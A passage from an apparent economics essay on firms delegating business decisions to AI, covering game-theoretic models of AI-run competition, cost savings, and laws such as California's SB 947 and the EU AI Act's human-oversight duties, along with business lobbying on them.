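The paper's example uses the cement makers' prices and costs, except that the agents sometimes receive a wrong report of the price. Each agent can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and initially estimates that these will earn 837, 778 and 534 respectively. Without any threat or agreement to keep the price up, both choose 22.5 and earn about 1,013 each, compared with 900 in ordinary competition. An agent could earn 1,125 by switching to 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5, but the good results from 22.5 keep it from trying anything else.

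In the same market, delegation left each firm with 648 when owners ordered their agents to oversell, and with 1,013 here. The starting estimates explain much of the difference. If they had favoured 30 units, both agents could have kept choosing that quantity and earned 900 each.

High profits lock firms into their existing business models. Firms may still launch products and improve their factories, but they stop trying new business models long before they run out of options. People can restart the search by adding a business model that the AI could not have considered, such as serving a group of customers that nobody had recognised as different. The paper examines when a manager would find this worth the effort.

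Suppose that a firm's present course is worth €100 million, and that a search costing €2 million has a 50% chance of finding a way to save €3 million a year. The market would take two years to settle again, with a 90% chance that the comfortable profits return afterwards, and money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today. The paper's formula puts the expected gain from searching at €9.7 million and the cost at €11.5 million, most of it profit lost while the market settles, so the manager doesn't search. If the present course were worth only €50 million, the cost would fall to €6.8 million and she would search. The better AI-run firms are doing, the less reason their managers have to change anything.

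The formula probably understates her caution. For the bad outcome, it deducts only an amount equal to the hoped-for saving, but the paper describes that outcome as aggressive competition that drives profits towards zero.

The case for needing people here also assumes that they can sense when the list is missing something, while current AI cannot. The paper supports this partly with models' poor results on the abstract puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. That evidence is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this model scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. The paper itself leaves open whether the human advantage will last. It also notes that firms run by people get stuck in similar ways, so lock-in alone doesn't show that an industry would have done better without delegating.

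The paper recommends that AI choose among the available business models as often as needed, without a manager approving each decision. Managers would meet at longer intervals to decide whether the list of models and the measures of success should change. This would be delegation in the sense used here, with people keeping control of the options but not the individual choices.

### Savings that reach customers

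All these cases leave out the most ordinary reason to automate, which is to cut running costs. A dilemma is hardest to find here, leaving aside the customers that firms may lose through layoffs.

Return to the cement makers, with owners who want only profit and give no orders to oversell. AI that plans the kilns and deliveries cuts the cost of a tonne from €10 to €4. Fershtman and Judd's equations for firms with different costs give these results:

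| | Price of a tonne | This firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | €40 | €900 | €900 |
| This firm delegates alone | €38 | €1,156 | €784 |
| Both delegate | €36 | €1,024 | €1,024 |

A firm that doesn't follow its rival in delegating loses €116 a day. But once both have delegated, each is €124 better off, even after passing two-thirds of the saving on to customers. With nine firms, customers would get nine-tenths of the saving and each firm would still gain a little. The price cuts by AI users in Menkhoff's experiment may have been an example of this.

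The example also weakens the usual story of the trap. In the two-hotel model, the share shift m did not depend on how delegation changed a firm's costs, so a firm could raise its own costs and still win customers. The cement maker wins customers only because its cement is cheaper to make, including the cost of any mistakes. If losing human oversight wasted more per tonne than the AI saved, delegating would lose the firm business, and it would have no reason to do it.

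A dilemma can return if the mistakes cost a fixed sum that doesn't depend on output, such as an occasional ruinous supply contract. Suppose these losses average €200 a day for each firm that delegates. A firm then earns €956 by delegating alone, compared with €900 if neither delegates. If its rival has already delegated, it earns €824 by following and €784 by holding out. Both firms therefore delegate, and each earns less than the €900 it started with. This happens when the fixed loss is between €124 and €240 a day. Below that range both firms are better off for having delegated, and well above it neither delegates.

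Even then, firms are trapped only if they have profits to lose. Where newcomers can enter easily, as in Gans's model of bakeries, high profits don't last, whether people or AI make the decisions. Some owners lose money while the industry adjusts. After that, returning decisions to people at every firm would not make the remaining owners richer for long, and customers would lose any savings from automation that had reached them. An online shop is closer to this situation than a cement maker is, because a competitor can open a website in a week but needs years to build a kiln.

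## Rules that keep people in charge at every firm at once

If firms are worse off because they have all automated their decisions, a law requiring every firm to keep people in charge would make them all richer. A few such laws now exist. How strict they need to be, and whether firms could manage without them, depends on which game the firms are in.

### What a rule has to achieve

In the hotels' prisoner's dilemma, each hotel earns 10 a year when managers set the rates at both and 8 when both delegate. A rule keeping managers in charge at both would earn each hotel 2 more, but a hotel that broke the rule would also gain 2, whatever the other did. If the unit is €100,000 and inspectors visit one hotel in ten each year, the fine must exceed €2 million to deter violations. The automation tax from the layoff model applies to every firm that automates, so it doesn't depend on catching violators.

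A fine of €1 million would achieve nothing there, because it lowers the expected profit from delegating by only 1. In the assurance game it would help a lot. With the fine, a hotel there holds back as long as p, the chance that its rival does too, satisfies

6 + 4p > 8 − 1

so it needs only 25% confidence in its rival instead of 50%.

The assurance game may not need a fine, since neither hotel gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps. Each owner could announce that she will keep her manager in charge as long as the other does, much as OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. A trade association could publish how many hotels still have a person setting rates. A common standard, such as a label on booking sites, would help guests notice the first hotel to drop out, which would preserve the penalty for delegating alone.

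If the hotels face no dilemma, the same rule costs each of them €1 million, and a hotel that breaks it gains €5 million. The fine would have to exceed €5 million, and the hotels would lobby against the rule. Only harm to other people can justify such a rule, as when software charges travellers triple during a storm.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competition law forbids many of the agreements that would get firms out of a prisoner's dilemma. The main provisions are Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and, in the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act. If two hotels agreed that a manager must approve every rate, neither would cut its price at ten in the evening, so a regulator would probably treat the agreement as a restraint on price competition.

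Good intentions are a weak defence for firms that agree not to compete. America's National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Regulators also punish firms that agree to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

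EU competition law exempts agreements whose benefits reach customers, if the restriction is necessary and leaves enough competition. Banks that agreed to have a person read every mortgage refusal might qualify, though they would have to prove that they met these conditions. Public promises carry less risk, but they can still draw regulators' attention. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines agreed to change how they announced price rises, after the European Commission became concerned that the announcements helped them coordinate.

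Even a legal agreement holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose each hotel in the prisoner's dilemma would delegate for good once it caught the other cheating. A cheat earns 12 instead of 10 until the other hotel notices, and 8 after that. If money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today, cheating pays only if it stays secret for more than about six and a half years. If better software doubles the share shift to 6, a cheat earns 15 and needs only a little over three years of secrecy. A bank could easily keep its cheating secret for that long, because its rivals can't see whether anyone reads its loan refusals.

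### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. From 1 July 2027, the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars public and private employers in the state from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation.

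An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must also have a person corroborate the decision. If she can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them. The law therefore forbids employers to go beyond the second degree of handing over described for the hotels, where AI prepares a decision and a person approves it. The law doesn't cover hiring, pay or promotion, and a union contract can waive it if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

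The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager three hours and costs $180, the penalty deters an employer only if the state catches more than about a third of breaches. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who enforce the law, can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry a large employer far more. Once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), so the courts will probably have to.

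*SB 947* (2026), an April analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes the kind of case legislators had in mind. A man named Diallo lost his job because a manager who had been laid off hadn't renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system shut him out, security staff escorted him from the building, and the firm took three weeks to find out why. The signed law might not have helped him, because it excludes databases and access-management tools, and a program that locks out anyone whose contract has lapsed may involve no statistics or AI.

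Dismissals are also an unlikely place for a Red Queen race. Guests don't switch hotels because a manager spent an afternoon reading a personnel file, so a hotel that automates dismissals takes almost no market share from its rivals, and a monopolist would have almost as much reason as a competitive firm to let software decide. The strongest case for the law is therefore the harm to workers, whose losses barely affect the firm's profit. The same probably holds for AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, which patients and courts already give hospitals reasons not to do.

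### Telling a real approval from a formality

Under California's SB 947, a reviewer may corroborate a dismissal with the same data that the software used. The April version of the bill had required an independent investigation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), written in June, describes a company whose AI cameras marked down its delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager who checks a driver's low score against the log of incidents will find that they match, while one who watches the footage will see that the driver did nothing wrong. The log and the footage are both the system's data, so a firm could plausibly claim to have complied after either check.

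An inspector who wasn't present could look at how often reviewers overrule the software. If the software is wrong in 5% of dismissals, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of those mistakes and never overrules a correct decision will overrule 3% of all dismissals.

| Error rate of the software | Dismissals a year | Chance that a careful reviewer reverses none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 54% |
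| 0.5% | 200 | 55% |

If reviewers at a large firm never reverse the software's decisions, they are almost certainly rubber-stamping them. At a small firm, or with better software, careful reviewers may also find nothing to reverse, so the test can't distinguish them from careless ones. Firms that know about the test can also pass it by reversing a few cases at random. Planted errors would work better, as they do for paying checkers, but the inspector would have to insert fictitious cases into a firm's own records.

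Courts can look more closely, but they are slow. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in removing drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. The drivers had gone to court in 2020.

### Oversight duties in Europe, and the duties of directors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Firms that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, but not room rates or most supply contracts. Companies that breach the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide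 turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but mostly lets firms delegate decisions to AI. People must confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to do so. A lender could let AI refuse loans and review the refusals later without breaching Article 14, though the EU's data protection law separately limits decisions made entirely by software. Article 14 comes closer than California's law to addressing what people lose when they stop paying attention, but an inspector would find it harder to establish whether staff could have stepped in than whether someone signed a form.

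The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In an assurance game, the delay itself can do damage. A bank that was ready to keep its loan officers because rivals would soon face the same duty must now guess for sixteen more months what those rivals will do.

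Company law already binds every firm in a country, but only at board level. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. English courts let directors delegate very widely as long as they keep supervising. After Barings bank collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses, a court disqualified several of its former directors for failing to supervise the business, even though others had been running the trading. The same would presumably apply to a board that lets software trade and never checks it.

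Directors' duties protect shareholders from a negligent board, but they can't free firms from a prisoner's dilemma, because directors owe those duties to their own company. If a hotel would earn more by unilaterally delegating decisions to software, a director who votes to hold back for the good of every hotel on the street has a weaker defence than one who votes to delegate.

### What firms' lobbying reveals

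Firms that want to hold back together but cannot legally agree to do so can still lobby together for a law, so lobbying is a natural place to look for trapped firms. American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the law would hurt competitors. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971, and the industry's advertising spending fell sharply in the first year. Much of that advertising had presumably just moved smokers from one brand to another. But the makers had another motive, because broadcasters had to air free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements, and most of those messages disappeared too.

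In California, by contrast, the Assembly committee's June list of registered supporters of SB 947 contained four unions and a political party, but no businesses. About fifty organisations opposed the bill, including grocers, restaurants, truckers, Uber and Lyft. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action supported it. They argued that software was dismissing workers without anyone checking, and cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about staff. A fifth of those managers let it make final decisions with no human input.

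If these firms were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game over dismissals, at least some should have welcomed a rule that bound their rivals. The opponents didn't defend dismissal by software alone. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said it appreciated the concern about workers losing their jobs that way, but that the bill went much further and exposed even the smallest employers to lawsuits. Most of its specific objections in April no longer apply to the law that Newsom signed:

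| Objection in April | Signed law |
|---|---|
| Duties apply whenever software "assists" a decision, however slightly | Duties apply when the employer relies primarily on software |
| Every such case needs an independent investigation | A person corroborates the decision, and may use the software's own data |
| Workers can demand raw data and the supplier's name | Employees can ask for a description of their data |
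| Employers can't use software to predict behaviour | Employers can't use it to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights |
| Independent contractors count as workers | Only employees count |
| Workers can sue under the act | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it |

In July, CalChamber's *Status Update Report on Major Legislation for Business* (2026) still listed the bill as one that would raise costs. After both houses had passed the final version, California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that it regulated low-risk software and created compliance burdens and legal risk. When Newsom vetoed a broader bill the year before, CalChamber (2025) offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". Opposition to this much narrower bill is some evidence that employers would rather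 not have the rule at all, which fits a game with no dilemma.

Uber and Lyft are the closest match to the two hotels because they compete for the same riders and the April bill would have bound both. They opposed it because it overlapped with existing rules, including a driver appeals process from a 2020 ballot measure and a 2025 law that lets drivers bargain collectively over removals. If those rules already keep the companies from competing by removing drivers carelessly, a second set would only burden them. Their opposition is therefore weak evidence about whether they would want restraint if neither were bound.

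Cities, counties and school administrators opposed the bill too. They have no rivals that could take their customers, so a competitive race can't explain their opposition. They objected to the extra work for personnel departments and the risk of lawsuits, and said nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing the software. Businesses could have opposed the bill for the same reasons, whether or not they were trapped in a race. Even the trapped hotels, which each gain 2 from a rule that binds both, would oppose the rule if its paperwork cost them 3 each.

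The same lobby's position on hospitals supports this explanation. CalChamber opposed AB 1979 until amendments relaxed the oversight requirements and liability provisions, then became neutral. The final act still keeps the decision with a doctor or nurse, so CalChamber seems to have objected mainly to the rule's cost. Support for a rule can mislead in the opposite direction. A chain of 200 hotels can spread the cost of a compliance department that would ruin a single guesthouse, so it might back a strict rule to weaken its small rivals. There is no sign of this with California's bill, since associations of large and small employers were on the same side.

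In July 2025, the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The Commission proposed the delay that November, saying that the technical standards firms needed in order to comply weren't ready. Consumer and digital-rights groups, including BEUC and EDRi, opposed the delay because they said it would leave people unprotected for longer.

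The request covered much more than human oversight, since high-risk systems also need risk assessments, good data, record-keeping and technical documentation. A bank might want the oversight rules in Article 14 immediately but never want the other requirements. A company that competes outside Europe has another reason to object, even if it is trapped. When both hotels have delegated, each earns 8. A rule that puts a manager back in charge at only one of them cuts that hotel's profit to 6 and raises its rival's to 12, so its owner would vote against the rule, even though they would gladly accept one that covered both hotels.
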